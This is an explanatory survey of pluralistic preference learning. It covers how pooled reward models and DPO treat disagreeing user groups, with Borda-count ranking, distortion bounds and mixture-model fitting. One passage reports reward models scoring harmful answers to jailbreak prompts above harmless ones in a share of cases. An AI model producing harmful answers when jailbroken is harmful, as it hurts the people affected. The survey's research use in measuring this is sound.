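# Learning reward functions for different user groups, and policies that serve them all

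## Reward functions, preference comparisons and policies

Learning from human preferences means training an AI system on people's choices between its outputs instead of on a written specification of good behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that chatbot developers rely on it because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can explain what makes it good. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a function that scores answers in agreement with people's choices, then train the system to give answers that score well.

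Usually, a single reward function is used for everybody. This is reasonable when people want roughly the same thing, but much less so when different groups want different things. Researchers have therefore recently tried to infer several reward functions from the pooled choices of many people, and to train a policy that does acceptably well for each group.

### One prompt, two people

A user types "I'm struggling with a loss" to a chatbot. One possible reply offers comfort through the user's faith. Another reminds the user that healing takes time and doesn't mention religion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) uses this case to illustrate two user bases with distinct values. Ana, a religious user from one group, might usually pick the first reply, and Ben, a non-religious user from the other, might usually pick the second, without either making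 a mistake.

The user's message is the prompt $x$, and each reply is a response $y$. Ana and Ben are annotators, people who supply choices for training, though many experiments use a language model instead. Each choice is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. A reward function $r(x,y)$ assigns a number to how much a person values response $y$ to prompt $x$. Ana and Ben have different reward functions, and nobody observes either one directly. A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the trained system's rule for choosing responses, which gives each response to a prompt a probability.

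This assumes that Ana and Ben have lasting reasons for their choices, and there is some evidence that people do. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. Two years later, 92.0% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. But those were general statements, and a single choice between two replies is noisier. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports how much each annotator's judgements varied within a theme, compared with a random baseline. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no clear split between reliable and unreliable annotators. A model of choices therefore needs to include both a stable preference and noise around it.

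### From rewards to choices and back

The standard model with that property is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of choosing one response over another depend on the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means "the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$", and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose Ana's reward is 2 for the religious reply and 1 for the secular one. Then she picks the religious reply with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. If Ben's rewards are 0 and 2, he picks the religious reply about 12% of the time. When the two rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance, and the choice becomes nearly certain as the gap between them grows.

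Adding 10 to both of Ana's rewards multiplies every term in the fraction by $e^{10}$, which cancels, so the probability stays at 73%. The same holds for any constant, even one that differs between prompts. We can therefore infer from Ana's choices how much more she values one reply than the other, but not how much she values either in absolute terms, or whether a reward of 2 for Ana is worth more or less than a reward of 2 for Ben. This becomes a problem when a fairness standard compares reward levels between groups. Multiplying the rewards does change the probability, because the model holds the amount of noise fixed. Doubling both of Ana's rewards, for example, raises it from 73% to 88%.

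Fitting works in the opposite direction, from observed choices to rewards. If Ana faces the same pair ten times and picks the religious reply seven times, a reward gap of $d$ gives that sequence of choices a probability of $\sigma(d)^7(1-\sigma(d))^3$. This probability is highest when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, or $d \approx 0.85$. Maximum-likelihood estimation chooses the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

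Real datasets seldom ask anyone the same question ten times. Developers instead fit a reward model, a neural network $r_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$ that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a common way to build it: start from the language model itself and add a final layer that produces a single score. Because one network scores every prompt, choices on one prompt also shape the scores on similar prompts. Training minimises the average of

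$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the model scores the chosen response 3 points higher, the pair adds about 0.05 to the loss. If it scores the chosen response 3 points lower, the pair adds about 3.05.

The loss does not depend on who made each choice. Ana's pairs raise the religious reply's score and Ben's lower it, so the fitted function is a compromise that may match neither person's preferences.

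### From rewards to a policy

With a reward function in hand, the obvious next move is to train the policy to earn as much reward as possible. Developers hold back from doing quite that. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can drift into strange text, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

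$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, draw responses from the new policy, take for each the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. The number $\beta$ sets the price of departure. (Halpern and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so a large $\beta$ in their survey means a weak penalty.)

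If the reference policy gives each of the two replies half the time, Ana's rewards are 2 and 1, and $\beta = 1$, then leaving the policy unchanged scores 1.5. Always giving the religious reply yields a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 1.31, which is lower than the reference policy's score. Giving it 73% of the time yields a reward of 1.73 minus a penalty of 0.11, for a total of 1.62, the highest possible.

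That optimum has a general formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy is best because, for a single prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Adding a constant to the reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, since it multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor. A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy favor higher-reward replies more strongly. At $\beta = 0.5$, Ana's best policy gives the religious reply 88% of the time, and Ben's gives it 2% of the time.

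Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, because it sums over every possible response. RLHF avoids computing it by using reinforcement learning, which samples responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy a little towards the ones that scored well. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither the sampling nor a separate reward model. DPO can be derived from the formula above in three steps.

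1. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$.
2. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it vanishes, just as an added constant does.
3. Put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, replace $\pi^*$ with a policy $\pi_\theta$ that has trainable parameters $\theta$, and fit it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood.

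To write the training loss compactly, divide a response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, multiply by $\beta$, and call the result $s_\theta(x,y)$. The loss is then the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with log-ratios of probabilities in place of the rewards. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

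A policy trained this way also serves as a reward function, so a method can look for groups using policies alone. At $\beta = 1$, for example, Ana's best policy raises the religious reply from 50% to 73% and lowers the secular one from 50% to 27%. The difference between the two log-ratios is exactly 1, which is her reward gap. However, the derivation assumes that a single reward function underlies all the pairs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that with several kinds of user, the average reward gap no longer determines how often people choose each response, so the third step of the derivation fails.

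### What the data record about people

How far a developer can go beyond one reward function depends heavily on what the dataset keeps besides the pairs.

*Group robust* methods use datasets that record a group label $g$, such as the annotator's country, with every pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives each known group its own reward $r(x,y,g)$ and trains one policy to minimize the worst-group loss, the highest average training loss on preference labels across the groups. This method doesn't need to infer group membership, but somebody has to choose the label in advance, and the groups it defines may not match the differences in preferences. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) similarly object to fixing rating criteria before collecting data, because cultural, political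 and geographical influences on preferences are hard to foresee.

Other datasets record only which annotator made each choice. The groups are then latent, meaning that some annotators share similar preferences but the data doesn't record who belongs to which group. Knowing who made each choice helps because several choices by one person give stronger evidence of their group than a single choice. A single vote for the religious reply is about six times as likely from someone like Ana as from someone like Ben, and three such votes by one annotator on similar prompts are about 230 times as likely. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assigns each annotator's whole set of choices to the reward function that fits it best, while Chidambaram and colleagues give each annotator a probability of belonging to each group. Both methods alternate between estimating membership and refitting,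 as in expectation-maximisation (EM).

Methods that tailor a system to individuals also need a record of who made each comparison. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses one such method, LoRe, which learns a small set of shared reward functions and describes each annotator by a list of weights on them. Estimating a new annotator's weights then takes only a few comparisons. Kirk and colleagues trained a version of DPO that learns a short code for each user identifier and uses a generic code for users it wasn't trained on.

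Many preference datasets don't record who made each comparison or which group they belong to. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) use only the preference pairs. They assume that each pair came from one of $K$ Bradley–Terry models, with the share of each model depending on the prompt, and fit all the models together. The models found this way may not correspond to groups of people. For two of their three training datasets, the researchers built pairs from ratings on separate criteria and mixed them, so the hidden differences between pairs came from the criteria.

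If half of all votes favour the religious reply, everyone may be undecided and choosing at random, or two equal camps may hold firm opposite views. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous two-way choices can distinguish these cases. Asking the same person twice can, because people choosing at random contradict themselves half the time, while members of the camps never do.

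On these points, Zhang and colleagues compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with two other public datasets. HH is Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRISM is the 2023 dataset behind the study by Kirk and colleagues.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
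| Keeps annotator-level data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Data that show several identifiable people judging the same item are rarer still. *Whose Gold?* (2026) searched for such data and ruled out PRISM, because no two participants rate the same conversation, and another public dataset, HelpSteer2, because it lacks annotator identities. A clustering method can still use PRISM, but it has to compare people by their answers to different questions, so it depends on the reward functions generalizing across prompts.

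Even perfect records of who chose which response are of little use if the responses are all alike. If the chatbot had given Ana two secular replies, her choice between them would not have shown that she wanted a religious one. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday prompts, drawing four responses at a time. In 60–80% of cases, the four did not include a response expressing traditional values, or one expressing "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security.

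A developer who holds Ana's and Ben's choices in one dataset has two tasks. The first is to infer how many reward functions are behind the choices, what each one looks like and who holds which. If group labels were recorded, this only requires fitting one function per group. The second task is to choose what to train. Separate policies can suit each person if the system knows who is typing. A single policy must use one probability for the religious reply, but at $\beta = 1$ Ana's best policy gives that reply 73% of the time and Ben's gives it 12% of the time. Any probability in between is worse for each of them than their own best policy, and choosing one requires a standard of fairness that is not in the preference pairs.

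## What one reward function learns when groups disagree

Fitting one reward function to everybody's choices averages the groups' choice probabilities, and the result can rank responses differently from an average of the groups' rewards. To see why, take a single pair of responses, $a$ and $b$. Group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the choices and picks $a$ with probability $p_u$, so the overall share of choices going to $a$ is

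$$\bar p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u$$

As with Ana's ten choices, maximum likelihood sets the fitted reward gap $d$ so that $\sigma(d)$ equals the observed share, here $\bar p$. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, in general, the target of the pooled fit is the mixture of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how much data each group supplied.

### Why strong preferences count for little

Suppose 70% of users prefer $a$ to $b$ by 1 unit of reward, and 30% prefer $b$ to $a$ by 5. The average reward favours $b$ by 0.8, because $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.8$. Users in the larger group pick $a$ with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$, and users in the smaller group with probability $\sigma(-5) \approx 0.007$. The pooled probability is

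$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 \approx 0.514$$

The fitted reward for $a$ is therefore higher by about 0.055. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that splits evenly, a policy trained on this function produces $a$ 51% of the time. A policy trained on the average reward would produce it 31% of the time.

A stronger preference in the smaller group wouldn't change this result. Its members already pick $b$ 99.3% of the time, so even if they preferred it by 50 units, the pooled probability of $a$ would only drop to 0.512. Noisier choices would help the smaller group. If we divide every reward gap by ten, the pooled probability of $a$ falls to 0.481 and $b$ wins, in line with the average reward. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, so when gaps are small, averaging probabilities is almost the same as averaging rewards. It flattens out for large gaps, so choice probabilities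 there contain little information about how strong a preference is.

More data doesn't bring it back, since anonymous choices can't distinguish this divided population from one of identical users who all prefer $a$ by 0.055. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general theorem of this kind: no deterministic algorithm that sees only anonymous comparisons can recover the ranking by average utility for every population, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. (Utility here means the same as reward.)

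### Ranking by Borda count

With three or more responses, one reward function usually can't match the pooled probabilities. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. Type A's rewards for three responses are 6, 1 and 4, and type B's are 3, 9 and 4. In the pooled data, response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, and response 2 beats response 3 in 52.0%. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, those two figures would imply that response 1 beats response 2 about 55.5% of the time, but it wins only 49.8%.

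The fit has to compromise between the pairs, and Siththaranjan and colleagues work out how. They define the *Borda count* of a response as its average probability of winning against the available responses:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and $p(a \succ b)$ is the pooled probability that $a$ beats $b$. Given unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and a model flexible enough to assign any reward to any response, the fitted rewards rank responses in exactly the order of their Borda counts. The reason is short. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each response's reward is zero, which forces the response's average predicted win rate to equal its average observed win rate. A higher reward always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the two orders agree. (The theorem adds a small penalty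 on large rewards, which leaves the order unchanged.)

Borda count is named after an old voting rule that scores candidates by their positions on each ballot. If users always pick the response they value more, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across users' rankings. A percentile reflects how many alternatives a response beats but not by how much.

Known defects of the voting rule carry over to the reward function. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, points out that this kind of training can fail to rank a response first even when it beats every other one head to head. Suppose 60% of users rank three responses $a, b, c$ and 40% rank them $b, c, a$, with no noise in their choices. Response $a$ beats each of the others 60% of the time. But $b$ beats $c$ every time and $a$ 40% of the time, for an average of 70%, so the pooled reward function ranks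 $b$ first. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer $c$ to $b$, the average for $b$ would drop to 40% and $a$ would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive to misreport as a weakness of RLHF.

The order also depends on which responses the developer compares. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO, where the ratio of trained to reference probability follows a Borda count weighted by how often each response appears in the data. In their three-response example, responses 1 and 2 are equally common. Raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% puts response 1 first instead of response 2, even though nobody's preferences change and response 2 has the highest average reward in both cases.

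In another of their examples, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. DPO ranks medium first, although medium summaries have the lowest average reward of the three. They also estimated rewards for political groups from a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked first an answer that was only each group's second or third choice, whereas "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each answer was compared changed the Borda winner.

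Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training does rank responses by average utility when users' deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, under a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. Ordinary random noise fits this description, but disagreement between groups usually doesn't, because a group tends to care intensely about some responses and not about others. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while a few need the information badly. The pooled reward function learns to give higher scores to responses that don't mention the grant.

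### The "impossibility" theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues try to quantify what a minority loses. They measure the *diversity* of two groups by the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference between the groups' chances of picking the first one. Ana picks the religious reply 73% of the time and Ben 12%, so their diversity is 0.61.

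The theorem assumes that rewards are linear: $r(x,y) = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y) \rangle$, where $\psi$ is a fixed vector of features with length at most $D$, and $\phi$ is a vector of weights. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights fitted to the pooled data and $\phi_u^*$ those that describe group $u$. Their Lemma 1 is

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

The number $\epsilon$ measures how far group $u$ stands out. For another group $j$, it equals the diversity between $u$ and $j$ minus the largest diversity between $j$ and any group other than $u$. The lemma requires $\epsilon$ to be positive, so $u$ must be further from $j$ than every other group is. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is their diversity.

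The proof first shows that pooling moves the choice probabilities at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ away from group $u$'s own. For example, with nine Anas for every Ben, the pooled probability of the religious reply is 67%, which is 55 percentage points from Ben's 12% and 6 from Ana's 73%. Choice probabilities can change by at most $4D$ per unit of change in the weights, so the pooled weights must also differ from group $u$'s. The proof assumes unlimited data. It also assumes that one linear reward function reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly, which the three-response example above shows is false in general.

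The *alignment gap*, written $G_u$ here, is what group $u$ loses, measured by its own reward minus the KL penalty, when it receives the policy trained on the pooled reward and not its own best policy. The theorem, as printed, is

$$G_u \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi}{64\,D^2 L_\pi\,\beta^2}$$

Here $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix formed from the features. It is positive only if the features vary in every direction. $L_\pi$ is $1/c$, where $c$ is an assumed lower bound on the probability of every response.

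The exponents don't match the proof. Its last step bounds the gap by a multiple of $\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\|^2$ and then inserts Lemma 1. Squaring the lemma gives $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2/16D^2$, but the paper squares only the denominator. Because $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is less than 1, the printed bound is stronger than the one the argument supports: for Ben it contains 0.55 where it should contain 0.30. $L_\pi$ is also missing a square, and the proof sets the curvature of the objective to 1 when it should be $\beta$. It drops the normalising term $Z(x)$ too. With these repairs the bound becomes

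$$G_u \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\eta_u)^2\,\epsilon^2\,\lambda}{64\,D^2 L_\pi^2\,\beta}$$

for a single prompt, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue after subtracting the prompt's average feature vector. The bound is tiny for real text, because a language model gives most possible responses a minute probability and $L_\pi$ is therefore enormous.

The qualitative conclusion still holds and can be derived more quickly. The formula for the best policy implies that a group's penalised reward under any policy $\pi$ falls short of its maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_u^*)$, where $\pi_u^*$ is the group's own best policy. With nine users like Ana for every one like Ben, $\beta = 1$ and an even reference policy, the pooled policy's shortfall is 0.83 for Ben and 0.01 for Ana.

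This expression also shows that the gap is zero only when a group gets its own best policy. If two groups have different best policies, any policy they share leaves a gap for at least one of them, whatever reward it was trained on. This includes the policy that Chakraborty and colleagues go on to train for the worst-off group. The theorem adds a lower bound on the gap for one such policy, trained on the pooled reward. It leaves open whether a single policy could serve everyone acceptably, and even whether a single reward function could lead to one.

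Their first experiment illustrates the difference. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences over film reviews. In the preference data, 80% favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The policy trained on a single pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. But a review can be both short and positive, and their max-min training produced such reviews, so the problem came from pooling the reward rather than from sharing a policy.

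### How well pooled reward models fit each group

For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. They told one group to choose responses that an elementary school pupil could easily understand, and the other to choose responses that only a PhD student in the field could follow. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. They fitted one reward model to the pooled choices and varied the ratio of users from the two groups.

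| Majority : minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Accuracy for the minority falls from 70% to just below 50% when the group ratio goes from 1:1 to 2:1, and by only another 7 points when it goes to 10:1. We would expect this from averaging votes, because where two groups firmly disagree, any clear majority decides the order and a larger one changes little. Accuracy for the majority rises by about 6 points at 2:1 and doesn't improve after that.

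The total is the plain average of the two groups' accuracies. If we weight the groups by the training ratio instead, accuracy at 10:1 is 69%, about the same as at 1:1. A developer who tested the model on data with the same mix of users as the training data would see no sign of a problem.

The policies followed the same pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each pooled reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained model on 50 prompts. From the 1:1 to the 10:1 mixture, the win rate fell from 56% to 55% by the elementary-school standard and from 52% to 45% by the PhD standard. With so few prompts, a difference of a few points could be chance. The annotators also followed opposing one-line instructions, so real groups may well agree more.

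Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar compromise in human data, although the hidden difference there was the labelling criterion. Raters picked the more helpful reply in half of the HH dataset's comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. A model fitted to the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, one fitted to the harmlessness half in 3.7%, and one fitted to both halves in 25.1%.

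They also fitted models that assign each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. In one version, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. Such a model can detect that labels conflict without information about who or what caused the conflict.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. Some raters wanted concise answers, some detailed ones and some technical ones. A single pooled reward model agreed with held-out raters 46.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Agreement was 56.2% for the best-served group and 40.3% and 41.2% for the other two. Separate reward models for clusters of raters raised overall agreement to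 67.9%.

The paper attributes the gap to a majority dominating two minorities. However, each group had 20 raters, so group size can't explain why one group did better. The reward model was a logistic regression on fixed text embeddings, and the test set held only about 15 raters, so chance or the details of the model could account for some of the difference. The researchers didn't train a policy. The experiment is reasonable evidence that one simple function fits three conflicting tastes badly, but weak evidence about what happens to minorities.

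### How much average welfare is lost

As shown above, pooled training can pick a response with lower average utility than another, but a method that reliably gets close to the best average might still be good enough for many purposes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the shortfall by *distortion*, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the learned policy achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the policy achieves the best average, and a distortion of 2 means that it achieves half of it. A method's distortion is its largest ratio over all populations.

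They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta_c(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $\beta_c$ sets how reliably choices follow utility. (It is written $\beta$ in the paper; the subscript distinguishes it from the coefficient of the KL penalty.) At $\beta_c = 5$, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

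On this scale, with $\beta_c = 5$, the 70/30 example's gaps of 1 and 5 become utility gaps of 0.2 and 1. If the larger group values $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0, and the smaller group values $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 1, average utility is 0.14 for $a$ and 0.30 for $b$. Without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives $a$, so its distortion on this population is $0.30/0.14 \approx 2.1$.

Some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

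$$\frac{\beta_c}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta_c}+1}{e^{\beta_c}-1}$$

when there are many responses. This is about 1.08 at $\beta_c = 1$ and 2.53 at $\beta_c = 5$, and it grows like $\beta_c/2$ after that. In their proof, a small minority values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority gives the special response 0 and every other response the same small positive utility. They choose the group sizes so that every pair splits 50/50. The data then say nothing about which response is special, although its average utility is higher than the others' by a factor that approaches the bound.

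A method that used several comparisons from each user might avoid the bound, because it could detect that the same people keep picking the same response. RLHF doesn't use that information, so the bound still applies to it, and to any other method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other one.

One method achieves the bound exactly. *Nash learning from human feedback* skips the reward function and looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats. That is, if we draw one response from each policy, users on average prefer the other policy's response at most half the time. The guarantee follows from an inequality for utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1:

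$$\sigma(\beta_c(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta_c}{4}\,u - \big(\sigma(\beta_c)-\tfrac12\big)\,v$$

Let $u$ be the utility of a response from the Nash policy and $v$ that of a response from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. The right side is therefore also at least zero on average, and rearranging it gives the bound. The argument works for any population and reference policy, and for any limit on how far the policy may move.

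RLHF does worse. Without a limit on departure from the reference policy, its distortion is at most the square of the bound, or 6.4 at $\beta_c = 5$, and for large $\beta_c$ it is at least about $\beta_c$, twice the optimum. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta_c$. The example that shows this has three responses. Nearly all users value $c$ at 1, $a$ at $1/\beta_c$ and $b$ at 0, while a tiny minority values only $b$. Almost all comparisons in the data are between $c$ and one of the other two, and $c$ nearly always wins, but the minority's votes give $b$ a slightly better record than $a$. The reference policy almost never produces $c$, so in practice the trained policy can produce only $a$ or $b$, and it produces $b$. At $\beta_c = 10$, with a minority of 2 users in 10,000, $a$ has about 500 times the average utility of $b$, whereas Nash learning guarantees a factor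 of at most 5 at the same $\beta_c$.

This example depends on a severe mismatch, in which almost all the comparisons in the data involve a response that the model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the responses in the data come from the reference policy itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in 2026 in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, where extreme values are capped. In what the paper calls a representative regime, the distortion grows in proportion to $\beta_c B$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its probability under the reference policy. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order $\beta_c$, within a constant factor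 of the best any method can guarantee. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down merely because users differ.

The two papers are compatible, and the reply considerably narrows the practical worry. In the textbook pipeline, developers sample the responses for comparison from the model they are about to train, which is the favourable case. Developers who train on a public dataset of other models' responses have a weaker guarantee, though the loss should stay moderate unless the mismatch between those models and their own is extreme. Neither paper supports the claim that RLHF maximises average welfare. Even in the favourable case, it can fall short of the best average welfare by a factor that grows with $\beta_c$.

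Distortion also depends on the zero point of each user's utility scale, which can't be inferred from choices. If the larger group in the 70/30 example valued $a$ at 0.7 and $b$ at 0.5, everyone would make the same choices, but the distortion would fall from 2.1 to 1.3.

A policy can achieve high average utility while giving one group none. If there are nine Anas for every Ben, always giving the religious reply maximises average utility, so it has a distortion of exactly 1, and RLHF without a KL penalty would choose it. Ben would always receive the reply he values at 0. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) obtains the same bound separately within each group, but its method requires knowing which group each user belongs to.

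## Inferring groups and their reward functions together

When a dataset records who made each choice but not which group they belong to, the usual approach is to fit a mixture model with $K$ reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$. Each annotator $i$ belongs to one unobserved group $z_i$, and a fraction $\eta_k$ of annotators belongs to group $k$. A *latent group* is the set of annotators whose choices follow the same reward function.

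This definition refers only to choices, so a latent group need not match any country, religion or age bracket. Members of a group must have the same tastes and also choose equally consistently, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the amount of noise, so differences in consistency appear as differences in reward. Ana, with a reward gap of 1, picks the religious reply 73% of the time. Someone who shares her tastes but answers more erratically might pick it 57% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.3, and the two would belong to different groups under the model.

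### The mixture likelihood

Suppose annotator $i$ has supplied $m_i$ labels, and in label $j$ chose $y^w_{ij}$ over $y^l_{ij}$ for prompt $x_{ij}$. Under reward function $k$, the probability of all these labels together is

$$L_{ik} = \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^w_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij},y^l_{ij})\big)$$

Since we don't know the annotator's group, we average over the possibilities:

$$P(\text{labels of } i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, L_{ik}$$

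Multiplying over annotators gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. The product over labels sits inside the sum over groups because all of one person's labels share a group. If the population is half Anas and half Bens, the chance that one annotator votes for the religious reply three times in a row is $\tfrac12(0.73^3 + 0.12^3)$, or about 20%. If every vote came from a new random person, the chance would be $0.425^3$, or about 8%. We can infer from the excess of repeated votes that there are two kinds of people.

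The formula also assumes that prompts carry no information about group membership. Chidambaram and colleagues state this assumption, which makes the probability of the prompts cancel out of their algorithm. The assumption is reasonable when a company assigns prompts at random, but less so when annotators write their own, because a question about prayer, for example, is some evidence of the annotator's group.

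### Why the fitting has to alternate

We could fit an ordinary reward model to each group if we knew who belonged to it, and we could infer each annotator's probable group from their labels if we knew the reward functions, but we start out knowing neither. Clustering annotators directly by their answers avoids this circular dependency only if they answered the same questions.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and improves the two halves in turn. Let $\gamma_{ik}$ be a provisional weight for annotator $i$ belonging to group $k$, with the weights for each annotator summing to one. Because the logarithm is concave,

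$$\log \sum_k \eta_k L_{ik} \;\ge\; \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \log \frac{\eta_k L_{ik}}{\gamma_{ik}}$$

The two sides are equal when $\gamma_{ik}$ is the probability of group $k$ given the annotator's labels, so the E-step sets the weights to those probabilities. The M-step then holds the weights fixed and changes the shares and reward functions to raise the right-hand side. The left-hand side rises at least as much, so the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. With neural networks the M-step is only approximate, but the likelihood still doesn't fall as long as the right-hand side goes up.

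EM can get stuck even though its updates never lower the likelihood. If two of the starting reward functions describe the same group, it may settle on a solution that splits that group in half and merges two others.

### Multiple intentions in inverse reinforcement learning

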